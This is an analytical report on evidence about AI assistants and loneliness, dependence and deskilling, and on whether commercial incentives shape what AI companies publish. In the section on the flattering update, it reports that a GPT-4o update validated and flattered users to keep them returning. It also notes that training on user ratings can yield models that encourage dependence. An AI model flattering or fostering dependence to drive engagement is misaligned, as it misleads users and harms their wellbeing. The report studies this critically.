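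The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than the short one, and people on the longer break reported seeing others in person more often. The average difference in time spent socialising was not significant (p = 0.077), although the gap between the two groups grew significantly over the fortnight. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the abstract that the break "significantly increased" time spent socialising.

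Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. About 8% of the written answers mentioned turning to people in this way, while 42% described little or no change. In Anthropic's interviews, according to 虎嗅网, 7% of people had begun turning to AI instead of asking others for help.

Two weeks after the break ended, when participants could use AI again, those who had taken the longer break were still less lonely. They also felt more competent, by 0.18 standard deviations. This is the closest outside result to the capability ratings in Anthropic's six-month study, and it suggests that using AI may make people feel less capable. But the difference in competence was not significant when the break ended, and only 442 of the 625 people answered the later survey.

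The experiment has its own weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break from technology to help them may report feeling better. The longer-break group could earn an $80 bonus and the other group less than $6, which may be why 86% of the longer-break group answered the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with only 74% of the other group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropouts. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed those who depend on it most.

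The study had some ties to the industry. OpenAI's Mental Health Grant helped pay the participants, and one author now works at Google DeepMind. Zhao and colleagues say that they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the grant and that OpenAI had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

### Why heavy users need not be lonelier

In its survey, Anthropic found almost no association between wellbeing and how much people used Claude. In an experiment, giving up AI reduced loneliness. Both results could be right, though they seem to conflict.

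The survey compared people who use Claude a lot with people who use it less, while the experiment compared having AI with not having it. Suppose a woman used to ask the man at the next desk for help whenever her spreadsheet broke, and they would end up chatting. If she stops asking him once she has Claude, she loses those chats whether she uses it for ten minutes a day or three hours, so comparing heavy users with light users would not detect the loss.

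Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this. The break reduced loneliness by about the same amount however much time people normally spent on AI each day (p = 0.965). It helped people with older ChatGPT accounts more, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines. But people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways, and Anthropic found almost no association between wellbeing and how long people had been using Claude.

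Differences between people can also hide an effect. For example, an extra hour of AI a day might make people 0.1 points lonelier, but the people who use it that much might tend to have office jobs, where seeing colleagues makes them 0.1 points less lonely. The two effects would cancel out in a survey, and heavy users would seem no lonelier than anyone else. Random assignment avoids this problem because it spreads the office workers across both groups.

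The effect may also have been too small for the survey to find. A difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. Anthropic's wellbeing measures had a reliability of around 0.65, which would shrink it further:

0.05 × √0.65 ≈ 0.04

Even with all 2,192 people who answered in March, a survey would miss a correlation of 0.04 slightly more than half the time.

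The two studies have consistent findings on general wellbeing. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' mood or broader psychological wellbeing. The findings differ mainly on loneliness, which Anthropic's questions about relationships only partly covered.

AI can also relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes experiments in which people rated their loneliness and then talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. The reduction in loneliness is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, because a man who feels less lonely after chatting with a companion app may then not bother to ring his brother.

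### Are the companies' findings milder?

| Outcome | Company research | Outside research |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone just after AI help | Shen and Tamkin: worse, d = 0.74 | Liu and colleagues: worse, d = 0.20 to 0.45 |
| Loneliness | OpenAI and the Media Lab: fell over four weeks, with no group that went without AI | Zhao and colleagues: fell slightly more after two weeks without AI than after one day |
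| General wellbeing | Anthropic: almost no association with amount of use | Zhao and colleagues: no significant change |
| Losing an existing skill | Anthropic: 15% of people interviewed reported a decline, with no test | Budzyń and colleagues: detection fell; Pedersen and colleagues: no significant change |

Only the first row compares randomised trials of roughly the same thing, and there the company reported the larger effect. Both trials were short, and participants did the tasks only because they were paid. The companies' findings look milder on loneliness and lost skills, where they relied on surveys and interviews or had no comparison group without AI. Such studies can easily miss harm, and can also suggest harm where there is none.

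This is little reassurance if a company chooses study designs that are unlikely to find problems. None of the companies' wellbeing studies randomly assigned people to go without AI, although a company could do this more easily than a university. But Anthropic ran a randomised trial on learning and published an unflattering result, so it hasn't always avoided strong designs.

Outside researchers have reasons to prefer striking results too, and Liu's title and Zhao's abstract both go further than their data. In some fields, outside researchers have done little work on deskilling. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling. The search did not cover medical journals, where the colonoscopy studies appeared.

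### Three outside groups and Anthropic's data

In August, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a pilot in which outside researchers designed studies of its usage data. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May, using the same tool as Anthropic's staff.

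Each group chose its own research questions. Anthropic chose the groups, all of which it already knew, and paid for the analyses. According to Anthropic's published appendix, its staff helped put the questions into a form the tool could use, and its legal and privacy teams checked them.

No outsider saw any conversations. The groups received tallies and descriptions of clusters after Anthropic's staff had reviewed every cluster. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study and gave the groups a brief reason each time. It said it shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how people had got around its safeguards.

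Anthropic could review the groups' drafts only for users' privacy, its own confidential information, details that might help people break its rules, and accuracy. The agreements otherwise let the groups publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic asked them to correct some descriptions of how the tool works.

These terms give Anthropic little power to suppress a conclusion but more power over the data, because its staff made the final decision about what to share. For example, it withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. That is a good reason, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the suspicion was right without seeing the results.

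The Stanford group's paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports that the user led the work and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. In 18%, Claude did the work with little or no human involvement, and this was much more common for some tasks, such as making slides (59%). Users usually reworked Claude's answers, and they were less likely to use them unchanged when more was at stake.

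This fits Anthropic's finding that people seldom hand over their judgement entirely, but it isn't a fully independent check because both studies used Claude models to label conversations with Claude. Shao and colleagues also found active teaching in 67% of the conversations they assessed, but acknowledged that whether users understood more depends on how they engaged. A student could, for example, paste an explanation of photosynthesis into her homework without learning from it.

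Shao and colleagues tested the labels on only ten public conversations per question, comparing a model's answers with their own hand labels. The model was right 56% of the time at first, so they rewrote the instructions until it got all ten right. A perfect score on ten new conversations would still be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%, and this score is weaker evidence because they had used the same ten conversations to improve the instructions. Anthropic also found that some of the groups' questions worked well on public conversations but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

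The other two groups had only early results in August. The Oxford researchers found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. None of the three groups measured whether anyone became dependent or lost a skill.

Some of the pilot's researchers also worked on the outside experiments. Dora Zhao and Diyi Yang of Stanford co-wrote both the pilot study and the experiment on giving up AI. Vishakh Padmakumar, who also co-wrote the pilot study, led the study of developers working to short and long deadlines. One of Liu's co-authors is at Oxford, but this alone does not connect her to the pilot.

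Because of the overlap, fewer separate teams are checking the companies than a reader would expect from the number of papers. The overlap doesn't mean that Anthropic influenced the experiments, and Zhao and Yang published a result that is unwelcome to every company selling an assistant.

### What outsiders still can't check

Anthropic released the same data that the three groups received, so anyone can check the Stanford paper's tallies, but nobody outside the company can check whether Claude labelled the underlying conversations correctly.

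The pilot also left out business customers and companies that build products on Claude. If a law firm had a business account, these studies would not show whether its trainees had stopped learning to draft contracts. Because each study used a separate random sample, researchers could not follow the same person from one month to the next. Anthropic said it would have to reconsider its privacy rules before supporting that kind of research.

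Anthropic believes the pilot was the first time outsiders ran public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. If so, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had offered similar access before. OpenAI has supported outside research in other ways, including the Media Lab's trial and the grant to Zhao's team, but in its work with the Media Lab, OpenAI analysed the real ChatGPT conversations itself.

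Anthropic has also announced $5 million in grants for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. The grants fund tests of its models, and researchers also get model access and technical support to build them. These tests can show how Claude replies to a lonely person, but not whether that person is lonelier a year later.

Researchers can get some usage data without a company's permission by asking users for it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 326 people shared their ChatGPT usage records for the follow-up. Those who had taken the longer break said they were still using AI less than the other group, but the records showed no significant difference. About 3.2% of the conversations collected from participants concerned relationships or personal reflection, which roughly checks OpenAI's figure of 1.9% of messages.

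## Do commercial incentives shape what is disclosed and how it is framed?

Commercial incentives probably shape what is disclosed and how it is framed to some extent, but the evidence doesn't show that an AI company has suppressed a study of dependence or deskilling. Former OpenAI staff have complained about limits on publishing other kinds of research, and usage goals have influenced ChatGPT's design. But Anthropic and OpenAI have also published several results that reflect badly on their products. Nobody outside the companies knows how many studies they haven't published, or why.

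### Where a company can influence the record

| Choice | How it could favour the company | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Study how often people seek comfort from a chatbot, but not whether they can do without it | Only the questions in published studies |
| Measure | Ask people how capable they feel instead of testing them | The measure, if the company publishes its questionnaire or classifier instructions |
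| Time span | Follow people for four weeks when a habit may take a year to form | The length of published studies |
| Permission to publish | Release a good result and keep a bad one internal | Very little, unless someone leaks the result or a court releases it |
| Framing | Open the summary with the reassuring finding | The difference between the summary and the data |
| Timing | Hold a bad result until after a product launch | The publication date, but seldom when the company knew the result |

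A company that never studies whether people can cope without its product can truthfully say it has no evidence of dependence. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material on ChatGPT, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, according to The New York Times. Some of OpenAI's staff already knew that people could become dependent on chatbots. Around 2020, they had debated the risks of Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology, and distraught Replika users had written online that they needed their companions to manage depression.

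OpenAI's research started late, and outsiders can't tell why. The company may have had more urgent problems, or may have assumed that a general assistant would not affect people the way a companion app does.

Framing is easier to check than disclosure. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026), a survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, found that 56% were at least somewhat worried about "cognitive dependency", meaning that AI leaves people unable to think for themselves. Anthropic called this a "mostly anticipatory fear". About a fifth of the worried people expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried.

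The same numbers support a less comforting description. Across both groups, the share who expected significant disruption was roughly:

0.56 × 1/5 + 0.44 × 1/3 ≈ 0.26

In late 2025, about a quarter of Americans already expected significant disruption if they lost AI. Anthropic's comparison does show that most worried people don't rely heavily on AI, partly because people who never use it at work worry more than daily users do, and many of them would lose little without it. But the comparison doesn't measure how common dependence is. Not everyone in that quarter is dependent, either, since most office workers would also find losing their email disruptive. Anthropic chose the gentler reading but also published the figures that let readers question it.

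Timing is hard to judge from dates alone. Anthropic released that survey in June 2026, six months after it ended, and its wellbeing study about three months after the second round of questionnaires began. Neither gap is suspicious, because large surveys take time to analyse.

Companies occasionally explain the timing of a disclosure. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), a post about users in mental distress, OpenAI said it had planned to share more after its next major update but published sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after talking to ChatGPT about suicide, sued the company. Public attention to such cases seems to have brought the disclosure forward.

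### Reasons to hide results and reasons to publish them

AI companies need people to keep using and paying for their products. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It hopes they will "subscribe for the long haul".

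People can return to a chatbot for different reasons. A nurse might use ChatGPT every morning to check her calculations, while a man might use it every day because he can no longer choose his lunch without it. Both will probably renew their subscriptions. If they pay a flat monthly fee, long conversations only add to the company's computing costs. A company can therefore sincerely reject the goal of increasing the time people spend with its product and still profit from their dependence.

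Evidence of dependence might drive customers away or pressure the company to change whatever brings them back. It could also help people who sue the company. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told The New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Anyone suing OpenAI would want internal documents that support her claim, so a company's lawyers have a reason to discourage staff from writing such documents.

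Lawsuits also give companies a reason to publish. A court can order a company to hand over its research, and a jury may judge a hidden study more harshly than a published one. Regulators can demand information, and investors can sue a public company that conceals a serious risk. But a company could meet many legal requirements with a general warning that AI may harm some users, without revealing how many are dependent on it.

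Candour can also be good for business. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. A company that seems more honest than its rivals might win customers. It might also find it easier to hire researchers who want to publish.

This gives companies more reason to publish some kinds of bad news than others. A problem that affects the whole industry, or that the company has already begun to fix, damages its reputation less than one that only its own product causes. The Trio trial revealed a problem for the whole industry, since its assistant ran on GPT-4o rather than Claude. Nothing suggests that Shen and Tamkin chose GPT-4o for that reason, and many readers will assume that Claude has the same effect.

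### What happens when drug companies pay for research

Medicine has much better data on commercial influence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, published it.

A risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to have them. If 50% of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

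| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Dependence is a harm, so the figure for harms is the most relevant to AI companies, but it is also the least certain. Sponsored studies could be anywhere from about a third less likely than unsponsored studies to report favourable results on harms to nearly three times as likely. Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as very low in quality, so the review does not prove that companies play down harms.

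Conclusions match results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, which is a good reason to read past the summary. On the reported figure, if they matched in 90% of independent studies, they would match in only about 75% of sponsored ones. The AI companies' reports also contain mismatches, but not always in the company's favour, as with OpenAI's overstated claim about non-personal conversations.

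Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The review concluded that industry bias exists and that the standard checks can't explain it. For example, a manufacturer could run an excellent trial that compares its drug with a rival drug at too low a dose. Part of the difference in results might also be innocent, if companies mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising.

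A well-run study of AI can likewise answer a question that is convenient for the company. For example, the trial by OpenAI and the Media Lab compared versions of ChatGPT only with each other.

The comparison with medicine is limited. Drug companies usually need successful trials before they can sell a new drug, and they have to show regulators the results. An AI company can launch a chatbot without studying dependence at all, so it has less to gain from a favourable study and can more easily avoid an unfavourable one. Lundh and colleagues could also compare many industry-funded and independent studies. In research on AI and learning, only one company trial closely matches outside trials, and it found a larger harm than they did.

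### Meta's study of people who left Facebook

A closer parallel to research on AI dependence comes from a US lawsuit against Meta, which owns Facebook. According to Fast Company, Meta found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. It then ended the project without publishing the findings.

Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a court filing by Motley Rice, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side. In the filing, one Meta researcher allegedly wrote that a study "does show causal impact on social comparison", Carrier Management (2025) reported. Another feared that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

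Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a statement quoted by LegalReader, he said that Meta had designed the study to overcome "expectation effects", in which people feel better because they expect to, but that the design failed in a pilot. Stone also said that Meta had listened to parents for over a decade and made real changes to protect teenagers.

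The objection about expectations is reasonable, because someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people unhappy may well report feeling better after a week away from it. Some staff rejected that explanation, according to the filing, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which messages to quote. The study could not have quantified harm to teenage girls unless they took part in it, so what Meta allegedly told Congress may have been literally true.

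Still, a flawed method justifies publishing a study with a warning as much as it justifies withholding the study. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to give up AI assistants, the participants also knew they were taking a break. The researchers published anyway, and readers can decide how much to discount the result. Shen and Tamkin also described the pilots of their trial that went wrong.

It matters whether Meta would also have stopped the project if people had felt worse without Facebook. A plan written before the pilot that set the conditions for stopping could help answer that. Stone's description of a staged study suggests Meta may have had one.

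Like Meta, AI companies hold the data, profit when people return and can end a study before anyone outside hears of it. Those conditions helped make this dispute possible. AI companies' internal research could also be just as useful to the public as Meta's. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a case study from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, set out to examine how such research could fill gaps in the evidence on social media and teenagers' mental health.

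The Meta and OpenAI cases differ in two important ways. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it has a more direct interest in how long people stay than a company that relies on subscriptions. The Meta filing also concerns a particular study, with a known result and messages from the people who worked on it, while the complaints about OpenAI's research are much less specific.

### Researchers who left OpenAI

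In December 2025, news outlets reported that economists had left OpenAI because it was reluctant to publish unfavourable work. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo's summary of a WIRED article.

eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* also drew on WIRED. It reported that people who spoke anonymously thought OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing on economic harms, such as job losses, and preferred positive findings. One such finding was that OpenAI's AI saves its users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company's approach, arguing that it should help to solve the problems AI creates as well as publish research about them.

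Kwon's argument explains why OpenAI might spend more on solutions, but not why it would hold back a finished paper, if it did so. A company can build a retraining programme and still publish its forecast of job losses.

OpenAI's economic researchers may have hesitated to publish findings that would embarrass the company, even without anyone banning a paper, because their boss answered to the person in charge of public affairs. According to Gizmodo, the team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The researchers had previously belonged to a team led by Miles Brundage that studied how ready the world was for more powerful AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding that team and moving its economic researchers to Chatterji.

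In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he left partly to have "more freedom to publish". He also wanted to be more independent and to work on issues affecting the whole industry. He still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. A few months earlier, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people.

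These accounts are more convincing together than separately, because the three men worked on different subjects and left at different times. But people who leave a company are more likely than those who stay to have found it frustrating, and former colleagues may have influenced each other's views. None of the three complained about research on dependence or deskilling. OpenAI published its studies with the Media Lab in March 2025, after Brundage left and before the economists' complaints became public.

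OpenAI may put more pressure on economic research than on research into dependence because job losses matter more to governments. It may also have held back dependence research without anyone complaining in public. The departures make such pressure plausible, but they don't show which studies, if any, it affected.

### The flattering update and the goal for daily users

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about how ChatGPT came to flatter its users. In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and tested several versions on some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to return daily.

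The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH, an update to the chatbot, was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users complained immediately, and within two days the company decided to withdraw it.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged had been too sycophantic. But the March version was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, so it had a reason other than engagement to keep a flattering model.

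OpenAI found that it had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This could happen at any company that trains models on user ratings. Anthropic later found that people tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations with Claude favourably. A company can therefore unintentionally train a model to encourage dependence.

OpenAI's next standard model, GPT-5, validated users less. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been so intense. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

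That same month, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed signs of heightened attachment. Readers would have understood the company's position better if they had also known about the growth target.

OpenAI could reach its target of 5% growth by attracting new people or by making ChatGPT better at ordinary work, so the target isn't evidence that it wanted dependent users. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Two months before Turley's message, OpenAI had disclosed that it tracks this. The reporting is good evidence that commercial measures influenced the product, but it contains little about whether they influenced which studies OpenAI published.

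### The bad results that companies did publish

AI companies have published some unwelcome findings, including that developers learned less with an AI assistant, that heavy ChatGPT users reported more emotional dependence, and that Claude users' confidence in their abilities fell. Publishing had downsides for the companies. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* treated the OpenAI and Media Lab studies as a warning to companies that build chatbots for engagement. Anthropic also gave up some control when it agreed that outside groups could publish inconvenient findings from its data.

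These examples rule out total suppression but not selective disclosure, because nobody outside the companies knows how many studies they have run. Suppose a company completes 20 studies, half with good news and half with bad. It publishes nine of the good ones but only five of the bad ones, hiding half of the bad news. A reader who sees only the 14 published studies, more than a third of them unflattering, may conclude that the company is remarkably honest.

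At least one relevant internal document, OpenAI's report on requests for life advice, was leaked, so OpenAI evidently knew things about personal use that it had not announced. But companies don't publish most of their internal documents, and OpenAI may have planned to release these findings later.

Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI also run chatbots, and they have the same choice about whether to study dependence and publish the results. Anthropic and OpenAI get more of the attention, but that doesn't mean the others have found or published nothing. A fair comparison would require a systematic search of each company's papers, announcements and safety reports. Press coverage can't replace that search, because a company that publishes a worrying study gets worrying headlines, while a rival that never ran one may get none. This gives every company a reason to stay silent.

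### What the companies changed afterwards

A company that takes its findings seriously should be willing to change its product, even if this costs it money or users.

| Change | When | Likely cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions | August 2025 | Very small, because users can keep chatting with one click |
| GPT-5 validates users less than GPT-4o did | August 2025 | Larger, because some users found it cold |
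| OpenAI tests models for emotional reliance before release | Announced October 2025 | Small, unless a bad result delays a release |
| Claude Code and ChatGPT offer modes for learning | Before Anthropic announced the Trio results | Small, because they are optional |
| Claude users can review their habits and set break reminders | July 2026 | Small, because they are optional |

According to The New York Times, the idea for break reminders came out of OpenAI's study with the Media Lab. The safety researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and three employees said some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI shelved the idea for months, until after reports of serious harm to some users.

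The colleagues were right that the study could not show that long sessions cause harm, but a reminder that people can dismiss needs much less evidence than a ban. OpenAI had also released HH over the objections of its own tone team, partly because people returned to it more often. It may have trusted that result more because tests on live users can include far more people than a trial with 981 people. Even so, an increase in return visits isn't evidence that an update is good for people.

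Learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, address the problem that Shen and Tamkin measured. Anthropic described these modes as already available when it announced the Trio results, so they can't be a response to the published trial. They are least likely to help the people who need them most. A student who wants to finish an essay by midnight has little reason to switch on a mode that makes her do more of the thinking.

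Anthropic's reflection feature has a clearer connection to research. Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* reports that Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, said the feature came out of a company study in which people expressed both optimism and anxiety about AI. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) explains that the feature shows people which topics they bring to Claude and when they use it most, and lets them set quiet hours and break reminders. It also occasionally asks what they want to keep doing themselves, even if Claude could do it faster.

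Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) compared the feature to the screen-time tools on phones, and The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* called it a "brake pedal". But the feature also gives advice on getting more out of Claude. When Engadget's reporter tried it, the dashboard recommended creating a custom fact-checking tool inside Claude, which the reporter found helpful. Linthicum said Anthropic wants people to meet their goals more efficiently and "hopefully get off of Claude". The advice could help them do that, or it could give them another reason to come back.

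At launch, the dashboard did not show how much time people spent with Claude. Linthicum said Anthropic had not been tracking time spent, partly because its product team "didn't want to maximize" it. Not tracking time makes it harder for the team to try to increase it, but also harder to notice someone who talks to Claude all night. In July, Anthropic promised to show users their own time. By December, its researchers had compared people's minutes of use with their wellbeing, so the company could calculate time spent when it wanted to.

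Changes that risk losing users are usually better evidence of a company's sincerity than careful wording. Any company can write that it wants people to thrive, but one that cares only about growth would be much less willing to make a popular chatbot less flattering. GPT-5 is therefore stronger evidence than a break reminder, since OpenAI was willing to release a colder model that some users disliked.

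It also shows why cost alone is not enough. OpenAI may not have expected the complaints. By mid-October, Altman had announced that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". Giving adults that choice was reasonable if the safeguards worked, but if they didn't, OpenAI had partly reversed an expensive safety improvement at a time when it wanted more daily users.

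A company can also make a costly change because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity. For users, the motive matters less than whether the change works, and outside tests of GPT-5 were encouraging. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.
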